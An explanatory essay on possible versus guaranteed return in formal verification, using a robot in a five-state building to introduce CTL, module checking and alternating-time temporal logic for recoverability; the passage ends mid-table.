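# Possible and Guaranteed Return in Environments the Agent Does Not Control

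## The agent, its environment and the state to return to

A system is recoverable if it can get back to an acceptable state after leaving it. Protocol designers want a network link to return to idle after a failed transmission, and roboticists want a robot that has strayed from its charger to be able to get back. People who let AI agents work on their files want recoverability too. "Can" may mean only that some course of events ends in the acceptable state, or it may mean that the system has a way of getting there whatever anybody else does. There are also guarantees of intermediate strength, such as a return with probability one. When the system alone decides what happens next, a possible return is also a guaranteed one. When chance, other people, other programs or an opponent can also affect what happens, a return may be possible without being guaranteed.

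Possible and guaranteed return have exact definitions in AI planning and in formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and programs from mathematical models of them. The definitions use few concepts, and one small example can introduce them.

### A robot and five places

A robot works in a building, and its home is a place called H. From H it can stay put or go to S, C or L. An open corridor leads from S back to H. C is behind a door that other people open and shut, so when the robot tries the door, it either gets through to H or stays at C. L is a lift that takes the robot either to H or to the cellar, X, which has no way out.

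| State | What the robot may do | Where it can be next |
|---|---|---|
| H (home) | stay, or go to S, C or L | wherever it chose |
| S (corridor) | walk | H |
| C (door) | try the door | H or C |
| L (lift) | ride | H or X |
| X (cellar) | wait | X |

The five places are the *states* of the model. A state is a snapshot of what the modeller has decided to track, which here is only the robot's location and not the position of the door. A *transition* is a pair of states in which the second can come directly after the first. The building has ten transitions, counting the loops at H, C and X. A *path* is an endless sequence of states in which every step is a transition, for instance C, C, H, S, H, S and so on. Paths are endless by convention, so X has a loop that lets a path continue once the robot is in the cellar.

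*Home* is the state or set of states to which somebody wants the system to return. In the example it is H alone, but a robot with three chargers would have a home of three states. *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) gives the usual engineering reason for wanting a home. In many systems the initial state is an idle state from which the system can exercise its various capabilities, so it should be possible to return there. Designers usually ensure this with a reset, a transition that leads from every reachable state directly to the initial state. Modellers mostly leave the reset out of the graph because it adds an edge to every node, so a graph can make a machine look less recoverable than it is. In the robot example, no reset has been left out, and nobody carries the robot up from the cellar.

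The word "home" has a stricter meaning in the theory of Petri nets, a notation for concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. Memmi and *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022) both define a "home space" as a set that can be reached by some path from every state the system can reach. H would not be a home state by that definition, because the robot can end up in X. The definition includes one particular notion of return, whereas "home" here means only the destination and leaves open in what sense the robot can get there.

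A *trap* is a state from which no path leads home. X is the only one in the building. Going to L may be unwise, but L is not a trap, because one of its two transitions leads to H. An agent may still be able to move between traps. If the cellar had two rooms and the robot could only roll back and forth between them, both rooms would be traps. Memmi's related term *sink* means a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. Unlike a trap, a sink may contain home, so being in one does not necessarily prevent return.

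### Some path, every path, eventually, always

Claims about paths get long in English, so people in verification often write them in computation tree logic (CTL). The tree shows all possible futures from a starting state. It has a branch for each transition from that state, and the end of every branch splits in the same way, without end. CTL's operators describe a single path. The basic ones are "next" and "until", and "until" is enough to define F and G, the two that matter most for questions about return. Two quantifiers, E and A, turn a description of a path into a claim about the state where the path starts.

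- F means "eventually". F H is true of the path C, C, H, S, …, because the robot is at H in the third position.
- G means "always". G C is true of the path C, C, C, …, on which the robot finds the door shut at every try.
- E means "for some path". E G C is true at C, because the path just mentioned starts there.
- A means "for every path". A F H is true at S, because every path from S goes to H in one step.

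*Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), a set of course slides, reads AF as "inevitable" and EF as "holds potentially". The quantifiers A and E are duals, so reaching H is inevitable from a state unless some path from there avoids H forever. Such a path exists at C, so AF H is false there. These operators can be combined into longer formulas. Two formulas recur throughout this subject. EF H means that some path leads home, and AG EF H means that wherever the robot gets to, some path still leads home.

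E and A range over paths without accounting for how a path comes about, which is a serious omission for a robot that has to act.

### Strategies

A path is one complete history of the robot and everything around it. A *strategy*, which planners also call a *policy*, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it may meet. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines a strategy as a function that takes the finite sequence of states so far and returns one of the moves available in the last state, so the agent's choice may depend on the past. *On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) calls a strategy *memoryless* if it depends only on the present state.

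The robot has a choice only at H, so it has four memoryless strategies: always stay there, always go to S, always go to C, or always go to L. With memory, it has infinitely many more, such as going to C the first time and to S every time after that.

A strategy generally fixes a set of paths. Alur and colleagues use the term *outcomes* for all the paths that can arise while the agent follows the strategy. "Always go to S" has a single outcome from H, which is H, S, H, S and so on. "Always go to C" has infinitely many. The robot may need one try at the door or two hundred, and on some outcomes it goes through a few times and then never again. The robot's strategy is the same on all of these paths, so picking out a single path also requires specifying what happens at the door.

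### What a fork in the graph can stand for

Four arrows leave H, two leave C and two leave L. The state alone therefore does not determine what comes next, a property called *nondeterminism*. Stoelinga's *An introduction to probabilistic automata* quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who saw nothing mysterious in nondeterminism and attributed it to a "deliberated decision to ignore the factors which influence the selection". His explanation is correct but incomplete, because these factors can be of very different kinds.

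The simplest case is a choice that the agent itself will make, such as the fork at H. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, call this kind of nondeterminism "angelic". A planner can assume that these choices will go well, because the agent will make them to suit the plan.

A fork can also stand for a choice that somebody else will make, which Banihashemi and colleagues call "devilish". They split each step into an action by the agent and a reaction by the environment. In their main example, an agent drives a car from place to place, and the reaction to each drive is either a flat tyre or no flat tyre. They require that whether the agent may take an action does not depend on the reaction that follows, and that every permitted action has at least one possible reaction. In the same way, the robot can always try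 the door at C, but trying the door *successfully* is not one of its actions.

Nobody decides on a flat tyre, so treating it as a hostile move is a way of planning for the worst case, which can be too cautious. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes this point about a system with two users, Alice and Bob, in which Alice has a secret. One can assume that whatever settles the open choices knows the secret and exploits it. In some circumstances that may be too pessimistic, and it may be reasonable to assume instead that the choices depend only on earlier events, as if an "innocent" third party made them. The people at the robot's door may be innocent in this sense, since they may not know that a robot is waiting behind it.

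Stoelinga reserves probability for events that behave like a coin flip or the arrival of customers in a shop. Such events obey the law of large numbers, so over many repetitions their frequencies settle near the expected values. A fork without probabilities supports no such prediction, nor even the claim that both branches are equally likely, since that would already be a statement about probability. Modellers can also make the opposite mistake of assigning probabilities to a choice that isn't random. *Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) has the example of a vending machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. Modelling the customer's choice as a random event would describe a machine that lets a customer choose tea only 75% of the time.

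Finally, the fork may be there because the model leaves something out. A specification may deliberately allow several implementations, or the modeller may not know some fact about the system. Stoelinga's example is a communication channel that loses either one bit in a hundred or one in two hundred, and the modeller does not know which. In the graph, a fork between two transitions represents this ignorance, and each transition has its own probabilities for losing a bit. In some models, missing detail cannot be separated from real choice. For the automata in *Automata Describing Object Behavior* (2014), the same mathematical object describes a component whose designer has left details open and a component that chooses between alternatives as it runs, and no observation can tell the two apart. The robot's door is also partly a case of missing detail. If the modeller had included the door's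 position in the state, C would have become two states, one with the door open and one with it shut. The question would then have been how the door comes to be open, rather than what happens when the robot tries it.

A plain transition graph has the same arrows in all these cases. Farzan's slides include a drinks machine that takes a coin and then delivers either soda or beer, and the customer has no control over which. Its graph is a payment followed by a fork, and so is the graph of the machine with the tea and coffee buttons. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the customer can choose the drink.

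### Closed and open systems

The missing information is who or what settles each fork. Alur and colleagues add it to the model, starting from a distinction between closed and open systems. The behaviour of a *closed* system depends only on its own state, while that of an *open* system also depends on what its environment does. Jamroga and Murano stress that a closed model may still contain forks, so it need not be deterministic. In an open system, the choices that the system makes are called internal nondeterminism, and those that the environment makes are called external nondeterminism.

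Alur and colleagues model an open system as a game. At each step every player picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. In the simplest games the players take turns, so each state belongs to one player. Their example is a railway crossing, where the train decides whether to request entry and the gate controller grants, denies or delays the request. A train with permission may enter or give the permission up, and once it is inside, the controller decides when to reopen the gate to new requests. In the robot's building, H belongs to the robot, and C and L belong to the environment. It does not matter who owns S and X, because only one transition leaves each of them.

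A plain transition graph is the special case of a game with one player, who chooses every next state. In the robot's building, this player would steer the robot, work the door and run the lift. For such a player, L is no more dangerous than S. E and A range over the paths of the graph regardless of which choices belong to the robot and which to the environment, but a robot would need that information to know what it can bring about by itself.

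Jamroga and Murano show how much this can matter with the example of a cash machine that either idles or lets the next customer choose between a deposit, a withdrawal and a look at the balance. A deposit is possible, but the machine cannot guarantee one because the queue may consist entirely of people who never want to deposit anything. A willing customer cannot guarantee one either, because the machine may idle for ever.

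A full list of the possible paths does not show which outcomes the agent or its environment can force. Alur and colleagues describe a process that controls one bit while its environment sets another bit at every step. The possible paths are the same whether or not the environment sees what the process does in a step before setting its own bit. But the environment can keep the two bits equal for ever only if it sees what the process does first.

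The line between system and environment depends on whose abilities are in question. The drinks machine's choice of soda or beer is internal to the machine but external to the customer. For questions about return, it is useful to draw the line around the agent's choices. The *environment* is then everything else that affects the next state: the people at the door, the lift, luck, and even the robot's own wheels if they sometimes slip. The environment's "moves" are a convention of game theory, and the term does not imply that a lift has intentions.

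The graph allows the robot to get home from C, because there is a transition from C to H. If the people at the door open it whenever the robot tries, the robot can rely on that transition as if it controlled the door itself. If one of them is determined to keep the robot out, it may find the door shut every time and stay at C forever. If they come and go without regard to the robot, each try succeeds with some probability. If the door follows a timetable that the modeller left out, whether the robot can get home depends on the timetable. All of these situations have the same five states and ten transitions, but whether the robot can get home from C depends on who or what controls the door.

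## Possible return: some path leads home

The weakest notion of return depends only on the graph. A state satisfies *EF home* if at least one path from it contains a home state. Checking this for the robot's building requires knowing the ten transitions, but not who or what decides which branch is taken at each fork. H satisfies it trivially because every path from H starts at home, and what happens afterward doesn't matter.

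### Searching backwards from home

A single backward search from the home states finds exactly the states where EF home holds. The search starts with the set of home states, adds every state that has at least one successor in the set, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new.

In the building, the set starts with only H. The first round adds S, C and L, because each has a transition to H. Only X remains, and its single transition leads back to X, so the second round adds nothing and the search ends. H, S, C and L therefore satisfy EF home, while X is a trap because it does not.

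Logicians write the result as μY. (home ∨ EX Y). Here EX Y means that some successor is in Y, and μ picks out the smallest set Y that equals the expression in brackets. It has to be the smallest because the set of all five states also equals that expression, and in that set X would be included only because it leads to itself. Building the set up from home excludes X, since no path from X leads there.

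*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm for *model checking*, the automatic test of whether a model satisfies a formula, that covers all of CTL. The algorithm labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. For formulas such as EF home, it follows the transitions in reverse. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and transitions, so for a given formula it grows linearly with the size of the model. At the time, their experimental program could check several hundred states in seconds.

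The size of the graph is usually the obstacle. Alur and colleagues point out that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables can produce more than a billion states.

### Return from every reachable state

*EF home* holds at H, but the robot may be in the cellar two steps later. The stronger *AG EF home* requires a path home from every reachable state, as does the Petri-net definition of a home space.

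The computation of AG EF home starts with the states that satisfy EF home, removes every state with a successor outside the set, and repeats until no more states drop out. In the building, the starting set is H, S, C and L. L drops out first because it has a transition to X. H then drops out because it has a successor outside the set, and S and C follow because both lead to H. The set is now empty, so AG EF home is false everywhere in the building, although four of the five states have a direct transition home. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) gives the formula for this nested computation, which in the present notation is νZ. ((μY. (home ∨ EX Y)) ∧ AX Z). AX Z means that all successors are in Z, and ν picks out the largest solution.

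If the building's owner removes the lift, the robot can no longer reach X. Each of the remaining states, H, S and C, has a path home, and no transition leaves this set, so AG EF home holds at all three.

Even if AG EF home holds, meaning that it always remains possible to get home, the robot may never get there. On the path C, C, C, … it never gets home, although at every point the next try could succeed.

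The A in AG also covers the robot's own moves. Suppose the robot's program always sends it from H to S. This robot will never go near the lift, but AG EF home still fails for the building with the lift, because the graph has a transition from H to L. That is the right result if one wants to check whether any robot could get lost in the building. To check this particular robot, one deletes the transitions that its program never uses. Only the round trip between H and S then remains, so AG EF home holds. (If the program has a memory, the states must also record its contents.) But deleting transitions requires knowing what the program will do. If nobody can predict that with confidence, it is safer to leave the agent's possible mistakes in the graph.

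Linear-time logic cannot express EF home or AG EF home, because its formulas describe single paths and must hold on every path of a system.

### What a witness contains

When EF home holds at a state, a model checker can show why by producing a *witness*, a path from that state to home. The witness for C is a single step through the door, and the witness for L is a ride that ends at H. The robot chooses neither step. Along a witness, every choice goes the way that leads home, whether the agent or the environment makes it. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility", since it assumes that all the players work together. Planners call a plan backed only by a witness a weak plan.

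Some popular tools have no operator for "some path", but a user can still get a witness from them. The newsletter Computer Things describes how to do this in the specification languages Alloy and TLA+. The user has the tool check that the system *never* reaches the desired state, and if the check fails, the counterexample is a path to that state. If the system has several possible starting states, one counterexample shows only that one of them has a path. The method also doesn't work for combined properties such as AG EF home, because a single path can neither prove nor refute that every reachable state has a path home.

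A backward search may never finish when there are infinitely many states, but sometimes a general recipe for witnesses can be used instead. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) gives an example with two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by one in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by one in either direction. Lamport proves that it is always possible for y to become 17 eventually. His recipe restricts the steps so that x only moves towards 0 and, once x is 0, y only moves towards 17. From x = 3 and y = 20, this takes six steps. This is enough because the system permits every step in the recipe and, if steps keep occurring, the recipe leads to y = 17 from any pair of numbers.

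Lamport's recipe governs every choice in the system, so it isn't a strategy for an agent that controls only some of them, even though it specifies what to do in every situation. If the agent controlled only y, and somebody else controlled x and kept it away from 0, y would never change.

The difference disappears if the agent is the only player and each of its actions has exactly one result. A robot that ran the lift itself could follow the path from L to H as a plan, so EF home would be enough to show that it can return. AG EF home would still fail, because the robot could take the lift down to the cellar, but a robot that wants to get home from L has no reason to do that.

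### What the test can prove

EF home is most informative when it fails. If no path leads home, no strategy, luck or goodwill from other people can get the robot there. Clarke and colleagues use a failing EF formula this way in an example with two processes that share a resource. Each process may be outside its critical region, trying to enter it, or in it, and the two must never be in their critical regions at the same time. EF (both in the critical region) is false at the start, which proves that this cannot happen. The failure of EF home at X likewise proves that the robot cannot get home from X, although here the impossible event is a desired one.

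A transition is irreversible, relative to a chosen home, if EF home holds before it and fails after it. The building has one such transition, from L to X, after which no path leads home. The transition from H to C may be inconvenient, but it leaves a path home.

However, the test comes too late to work as a rule for choosing actions. EF home fails only in the cellar, so a robot that refuses to enter any state where it fails would still walk from H to L, which has a path home. At L the robot can only ride, and the lift determines where it ends up. Replacing EF home with AG EF home does not help, because AG EF home fails in every state, including S and C, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer the corridor to the lift. Neither formula identifies the move from H to L as the one to avoid, because that requires distinguishing what the robot controls from what the lift controls.

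A failed test proves that return is impossible only if the graph contains every transition that could occur in reality. If the graph omits a reset button, for example, the proof is invalid. A successful test can be wrong if the graph includes a transition that doesn't exist in reality, because the witness path may depend on it.

Lamport's more basic objection, in his own comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, is that nobody should want a possibility property as a correctness property of a system. According to Lamport, people who say that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine really want a customer who presses the right buttons to be someone who *must* receive the money. Possibility is too weak a requirement, because even someone without an account can get money out if a medium-sized meteorite hits the machine. By the same reasoning, the owner of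 a robot at C should want a guarantee that a robot that keeps trying the door will get through.

This seems right as an objection to relying on a successful EF test. A witness for C may be no better than the meteorite, and the formula does not distinguish a door that people open every few minutes from one they last opened ten years ago. But the objection does not apply to a failed EF test. The failure at X shows that none of the paths from X leads home, and Lamport considers that kind of fact about every path worth proving.

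Lamport came to see a use for possibility properties after he learned that Bob Kurshan regularly checked them. Checking them can reveal errors in a model. For example, a model of a keyboard should allow the user to press q at any time, because the system cannot prevent it. If the model rules this out, proofs about what happens after the key press are worthless. Similarly, if the author of the robot's graph had forgotten the transition from C to H, the claim "whenever the robot gets through the door, it is home" would be true only because the robot never gets through. A failed EF test at C would reveal the mistake.

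### Environments that remove the path

Lamport's informal objection has a formal counterpart. Alur and colleagues note that a component may satisfy an EF formula on its own but not as part of a larger system. For example, the robot and its door may satisfy the formula when modelled alone, but not when the model includes a guard who never opens the door to robots. The original graph contained a path from C to H only because it did not restrict the guard's behaviour.

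Kupferman and Vardi (1996), in *Module Checking*, turned this into a different way of evaluating formulas. They use a *module*, a model whose states are divided into system states (such as H) and environment states (such as C and L), like a game in which the players take turns. An environment may *prune* the tree of all possible futures by cutting off some of the branches at environment nodes. It must leave at least one branch at each node, because it cannot stop time, and it cannot cut branches at system nodes. Each way of pruning represents one possible environment. *Module checking* means checking whether the formula holds in every tree that pruning can produce.

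In the tree from C, each node that represents another try has two branches, one to H and one back to C. An environment in which somebody opens the door at the third try cuts off H twice and then leaves it in place, so the tree still contains a path home. The same would be true if the door opened only at the two-hundredth try. But an environment in which the door never opens cuts off H at every node, leaving only the path C, C, C, …, and EF home is false in that tree. Since the formula has to hold in every tree, C fails the module check, although it passed the ordinary one.

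For EF home, there is no need to go through the infinitely many trees one by one. Kupferman and Vardi call a state *safe* if no environment can produce a tree from it that avoids home altogether. Home states are safe. A system state is safe if at least one of its successors is safe, and an environment state is safe only if all of them are. This leads to the same kind of backward search as before, with a stricter rule for the environment's states:

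μY. (home ∨ (system ∧ EX Y) ∨ (environment ∧ AX Y))

The search again starts with H. S joins in the first round because its only transition leads to H. L cannot join because one of its transitions leads to X. C cannot join either, because one of its transitions leads back to C, which would already have to be in the set. The search ends with H and S. The four states that satisfy EF home in the ordinary sense also include L and C, where the robot depends on somebody or something else.

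AG EF home becomes stricter in the same way, since every reachable state now has to be safe. Removing the lift was enough for the ordinary check, but here the owner would also have to remove the door or wedge it open, because the robot can still go to C and find the door shut for good. Module checking still counts the robot's own bad moves, because an environment cannot prune the branches at H. A robot that only uses the corridor therefore still fails in the original building, unless the modeller deletes the moves it never makes.

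Requiring the formula to hold in every environment may be too much to ask, since few buildings have a door that nobody will ever open. *Module Checking Revisited* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1997) lets the designer state an assumption about the environment. For example, the designer of a machine that sells ham and cheese sandwiches might know that it is in a vegetarian village. The formula then has to hold only in the pruned trees that satisfy the assumption. This needs no new method, because one can module-check the implication "if the assumption holds, then so does the guarantee".

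The wrong assumption can bring back the collaborative reading of E that pruning was supposed to remove. Suppose nobody ever rules out the door's opening, so every C node keeps its branch to H. C then passes, because every remaining tree contains a path home. But such a tree can also contain the path C, C, C, …, and the formula requires only that *some* path lead home. Pruning removes the collaborative reading when the environments include those that leave just one branch at each of their nodes. In a tree of that kind, all the environment's choices are fixed, so E ranges over the robot's choices alone. The path home may still differ from one environment to another.

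### What it costs to consider every environment

Kupferman and Vardi compare the cost of the two kinds of check for several classes of formula:

| Formula | Model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| EF home and AG EF home | linear time | linear time |
| CTL without "some path" | linear time | linear time |
| All of CTL | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Linear-time logic (LTL) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

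Every algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially in the size of the input.

The two columns agree for linear-time properties because such a property has to hold on every path. Pruning removes paths but never adds any, so if every path of the full tree has the property, so does every path of every pruned tree. Conversely, one of the possible environments prunes nothing, so a property that holds in every environment also holds in the full tree. The same reasoning covers CTL formulas that only use "every path". AF home, for instance, already fails at C in the full tree, without any pruning.

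A formula that requires some path to exist lacks this protection, since the environment may cut off the branch that contains the path. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, use this fact to prove that no linear-time formula is equivalent to EF. Their model has two states and the same structure as the robot's door. The first state leads to itself and to the second, where the desired property holds, so EF is true at the first state. Deleting the transition to the second state makes EF false at the first, but any linear-time formula that was true there remains true, because every remaining path was already in the original model.

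Full CTL is so hard to check because pruning can encode the question of whether a formula is true in at least one model, a problem already known to be EXPTIME-complete for CTL. To prove this, Kupferman and Vardi construct a module in which every system state leads to a "ghost", an environment state with one branch to "heaven", where some statement q is true, and another to "hell", where it is false. By keeping or cutting the branch to heaven, the environment decides separately for each node of the tree whether q counts as true there. The pruned trees therefore cover every way of marking the nodes of an infinite tree with q, so some pruned tree satisfies a formula exactly when the formula is true in at least one model.

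This result matters little for recoverability, because EF home and AG EF home are far from the hard cases. The exponential time comes from the formula. Kupferman and Vardi show that module checking remains EXPTIME-complete for modules of a fixed size, but for a fixed formula the time grows only polynomially with the module. In the abstract of the journal version, *Module checking* (2001), Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper call it good news that existing tools handle the most common properties correctly or need only easy adjustments. For EF home, the adjustment is the stricter rule for environment states.

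Environment states can nevertheless increase the memory an algorithm needs. Without them, an algorithm can find out whether some path leads home by following one path at a time and storing very little, so the problem is in the class NLOGSPACE. This matters for a system with many components, because the combined graph may be exponentially larger than the components, and a low-memory algorithm never has to store all of it. With environment states, the algorithm has to establish that all successors are safe, and the problem becomes PTIME-complete even for EF home. Computer scientists do not expect such problems to have algorithms that use as little memory. Checking a large system against every environment may therefore run out of memory where the ordinary EF test would have been feasible.

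Checking becomes even harder if the environment cannot see everything. In the sandwich example, the customers do not know whether the ham is fresh, so their choices cannot depend on it. Such an environment must prune the same way at all nodes that look alike to it, and *Module Checking Revisited* shows that checking CTL formulas then takes time exponential in the size of both the system and the formula. An environment with limited sight is less dangerous if it would need the missing information to do harm. This makes no difference at C, because people can keep a door shut without knowing who is behind it.

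## Forced return: a strategy that works whatever the environment does

Module checking tests whether every environment leaves the robot some path home, and the path may differ between environments. A robot that has to act seems to need more, because it must choose one strategy without knowing which environment it is in, and that strategy must bring it home in all of them. A robot with such a strategy can *force* a return.

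### Players, moves and the quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩

Alur and colleagues designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for claims of this kind. Its formulas are about *game structures*, which formalize games where the players' moves together determine the next state. A game structure also lists the statements that are true in each state. Every player has at least one move in every state, and a player with exactly one has no influence on the next state. In the building, the robot has four moves at H and the environment has one. At C and L the robot can only try the door or ride, and the environment has two moves.

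The central formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where A is a group of players and ψ describes a path. (This A is unrelated to the A for "every path".) The formula is true in a state if the players in the group have strategies, one each, such that every outcome from that state satisfies ψ. Alur and colleagues also describe it as a contest. In each round, a protagonist chooses the group's moves, and then an antagonist chooses everybody else's. The formula is true if the protagonist can make the path satisfy ψ whatever the antagonist chooses. Forced return is the formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home.

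Whether the formula is true depends on who is in the group. Jamroga and Murano (2015), in *Module Checking of Strategic Ability*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works in two cubicles with a gate between them. At each step the robot moves or stays, and a controller opens or closes the gate. The robot changes cubicles only if it moves while the controller opens the gate. Together, the two can get the robot into the other cubicle, but neither can do it alone, because the controller may never open the gate and the robot may never move.

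The two quantifiers of CTL are the extreme cases. If the group contains all the players, their strategies together fix a single path, so ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F home means the same as EF home. If the group is empty, there are no strategies to choose and every path is an outcome, so ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩F home means the same as AF home. Forced return lies between the two, since AF home implies it and it implies EF home.

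In the robot's building, forced return coincides with AF H because the robot has no choices outside H. Suppose the robot could also stop in the corridor for as long as it liked. AF H would then be false at S, since the robot might stay there forever, but it could still force a return by walking on.

### Where the robot can force a return

The search for these states again works backwards from home. It uses an operation called the *controllable predecessor*. For a set of states Y, Pre(Y) contains the states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in Y, whatever the environment does. When the players take turns, this is the rule from Kupferman and Vardi's search for safe states: a state of the robot needs one successor in Y, and a state of the environment needs all of its successors in Y. The states with forced return are then

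μY. (home ∨ Pre(Y)).

In the building, the search therefore finds the same two states as before, and the robot can force a return only from H and S.

The search also shows how many steps a forced return may take. Suppose the people in the building now promise that the robot will get through the door by the third try. The state then has to record the number of tries, so C becomes C1, C2 and C3. C1 leads to H or C2, C2 leads to H or C3, and C3 leads only to H. The search adds C3 in the first round, C2 in the second and C1 in the third. The round in which a state is added is the largest number of steps the robot may need from there. In a game with finitely many states, a forced return therefore always takes fewer steps than there are states. The original C fails because no number of tries is certain to be enough.

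The rounds also give the robot a strategy, which is to move from each of its own states to a state that joined the set earlier. This strategy needs no memory, and Alur and colleagues note that memory never helps a player who can see everything and only wants to reach some set of states.

When the players take turns, the states that the search leaves out are exactly those from which the environment can keep the robot away from home for ever. From an environment state outside the final set, the environment can always choose a successor that is also outside it, and from a robot state outside the set, every successor is outside it. For example, the environment can leave the door at C shut and send the lift at L down. If the players move simultaneously, there may be states from which neither side has a strategy that is certain to succeed. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued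 Verification of Strategic Ability*, observe that functional requirements usually concern what authorised users can do, and that many security requirements concern what unauthorised users cannot do. In a game with turns, forced return is both kinds of requirement, because the robot can be sure of getting home if and only if the environment cannot keep it away.

With suitable bookkeeping, the search processes each transition only once. Alur and colleagues prove that checking an ATL formula of length ℓ in a game with m transitions takes time proportional to m·ℓ, the same bound as for CTL. Their result includes games with simultaneous moves, which they convert to turn-based games by splitting every step in two. The players in the group choose first, which leads to an auxiliary state, and the others choose from there. The size of the new game is proportional to that of the old one.

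As before, the bound applies to a game written out state by state. If a program describes the game with yes-or-no variables, even a single step of the search can be hard. Checking whether *some* next state lies in a given set is a problem in NP, and checking whether a player can *force* the next state into that set may be at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Collaborative and adversarial possibility

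The difference between EF and forced return matters in practice, and Alur and colleagues illustrate it with a real verification project. Gigamax was a computer with many processors, each of which kept copies of parts of the shared memory. A cache-coherence protocol makes sure that such copies agree with one another. Kenneth McMillan checked the protocol with SMV, an early model checker for CTL. One of the desired properties was the absence of deadlocks, where a deadlock is a state in which some processor, say a, is permanently blocked from a memory cell. The CTL formula for this was

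AG (EF read ∧ EF write),

where "read" and "write" mean that a reads or writes the cell. The formula is true if, in every reachable state, some course of events lets a read and some course of events lets a write. This is only collaborative possibility, because all the processors may be cooperating to give a its turn. Alur and colleagues suggest a different formula:

AG (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write).

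The ATL formula requires processor a to have a strategy for reading and a strategy for writing that work no matter what the other processors do. Alur and colleagues call this *adversarial possibility*. A protocol that lets the other processors hold the cell forever may satisfy the CTL formula, since they could also release it, but it does not satisfy the ATL formula.

Alur and colleagues argue that the ATL formula captures the informal requirement more precisely. It is also close to the guarantee Lamport wanted from a cash machine, but it can be too strict. If processor a has to wait for another processor to release the cell, and nothing in the model obliges that processor to do so, the ATL formula fails, even if every processor in the real machine releases its cells within microseconds. The designer would have to add the obligation to the model, and checking only the CTL formula would not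 have revealed that it was missing.

### Adding components

EF home can become false when a new component joins the system, as it did at C when the model included the guard, but forced return cannot. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ on its own, so does every larger system that contains it. The model of the component treats everything outside it as an environment that may behave in any way. A strategy that succeeds against this environment also succeeds against the guard, whose behaviour is one of those already covered. New components can still improve the robot's position. For example, a doorman who lets every robot through would make the return from C a forced one.

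This holds only if the original model allowed for everything the new components can do. In the robot's model, S leads only to H, so the proof that the robot can force a return from S does not cover a guard who parks a trolley in the corridor between S and H.

Checking the components one by one for what each might do wrong can also be misleading. Suppose that the robot should never end up in the cellar. Starting from H, the robot cannot force a violation alone, because the lift may take it back to H, and the environment cannot force one alone, because the robot may never go to the lift. Together, however, they can violate the requirement in two steps if the robot goes to L and the lift goes down. Alur and colleagues call a player's inability to force a violation alone *collaborative invariance*. Every component must have this property for the whole system to satisfy the requirement, but the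 example shows that this is not sufficient.

### A choice of homes

If home consists of several states, one can test EF home by testing each state separately. Some path leads to one of two docking stations if and only if some path leads to the first or some path leads to the second. In symbols, EF (p ∨ q) is equivalent to EF p ∨ EF q.

An agent that can force a return to one of two places may not be able to force a return to either one in particular. Suppose a robot waits in a hall with two docking stations that other robots also use. At any time one station is free, but the other robots determine which, and a display shows it. The robot can force a return to one of the stations by following the display. But it cannot force a return to station 1, because only station 2 may be free, and it cannot force a return to station 2 for the same reason.

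If the backward search starts from both stations, the first round adds the two states in which the display shows a free station, and the second round adds the hall. If it starts from station 1 alone, it adds only the state in which the display shows station 1. It never adds the hall, because the environment can choose the other display. Someone who tested each station separately would find two failures and wrongly conclude that the robot may be unable to recharge. A success for either station would be conclusive, because a robot that can force its way to one station can force its way to the set that contains it.

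Whether a robot can guarantee its return can therefore depend on how widely the designer defines home. If home means the robot's own charger, the robot may be unable to guarantee a return, even if it could guarantee reaching at least one working charger.

### Being able to return and actually returning

ATL formulas may contain other ATL formulas, so one can also write about keeping or losing an ability. For the railway crossing, Alur and colleagues write a formula meaning that whenever the train is outside the gate, it can get to a state where it has requested entry and where the controller is able to grant the request and also able to withhold permission for ever. For a robot that has to return more than once, three formulas are easy to confuse:

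- AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home means that the robot can force a return from every reachable state, including those that it would reach only through its own bad moves.
- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home means that the robot has a strategy that keeps it for ever in states from which it can force a return.
- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩GF home means that the robot has a strategy that brings it home again and again, infinitely often.

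At H in the original building, AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home is false because the robot can reach C, L and X. The other two formulas are true because the robot can go back and forth between H and S. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home also gives the rule for choosing moves that EF home and AG EF home could not. At H, the robot should pick a move that keeps it in H or S, the states with forced return. It may stay at H or go to S, but it may not go to L or C. Forbidding C may be more cautious than the owner would like if people open the door every few minutes.

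The last two formulas are not equivalent. Suppose a robot is at W, where it can wait as long as it likes or go to its charger, K, which is its home. K is faulty and drops the robot into the cellar as soon as it docks. At W, the robot can force a return in one step, and if it waits there for ever, it never loses this ability. So ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home is true at W. But ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩GF home is false there, because the robot can be at home only once.

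| | H, corridor only | H, whole building | W | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home | true | false | false | false |
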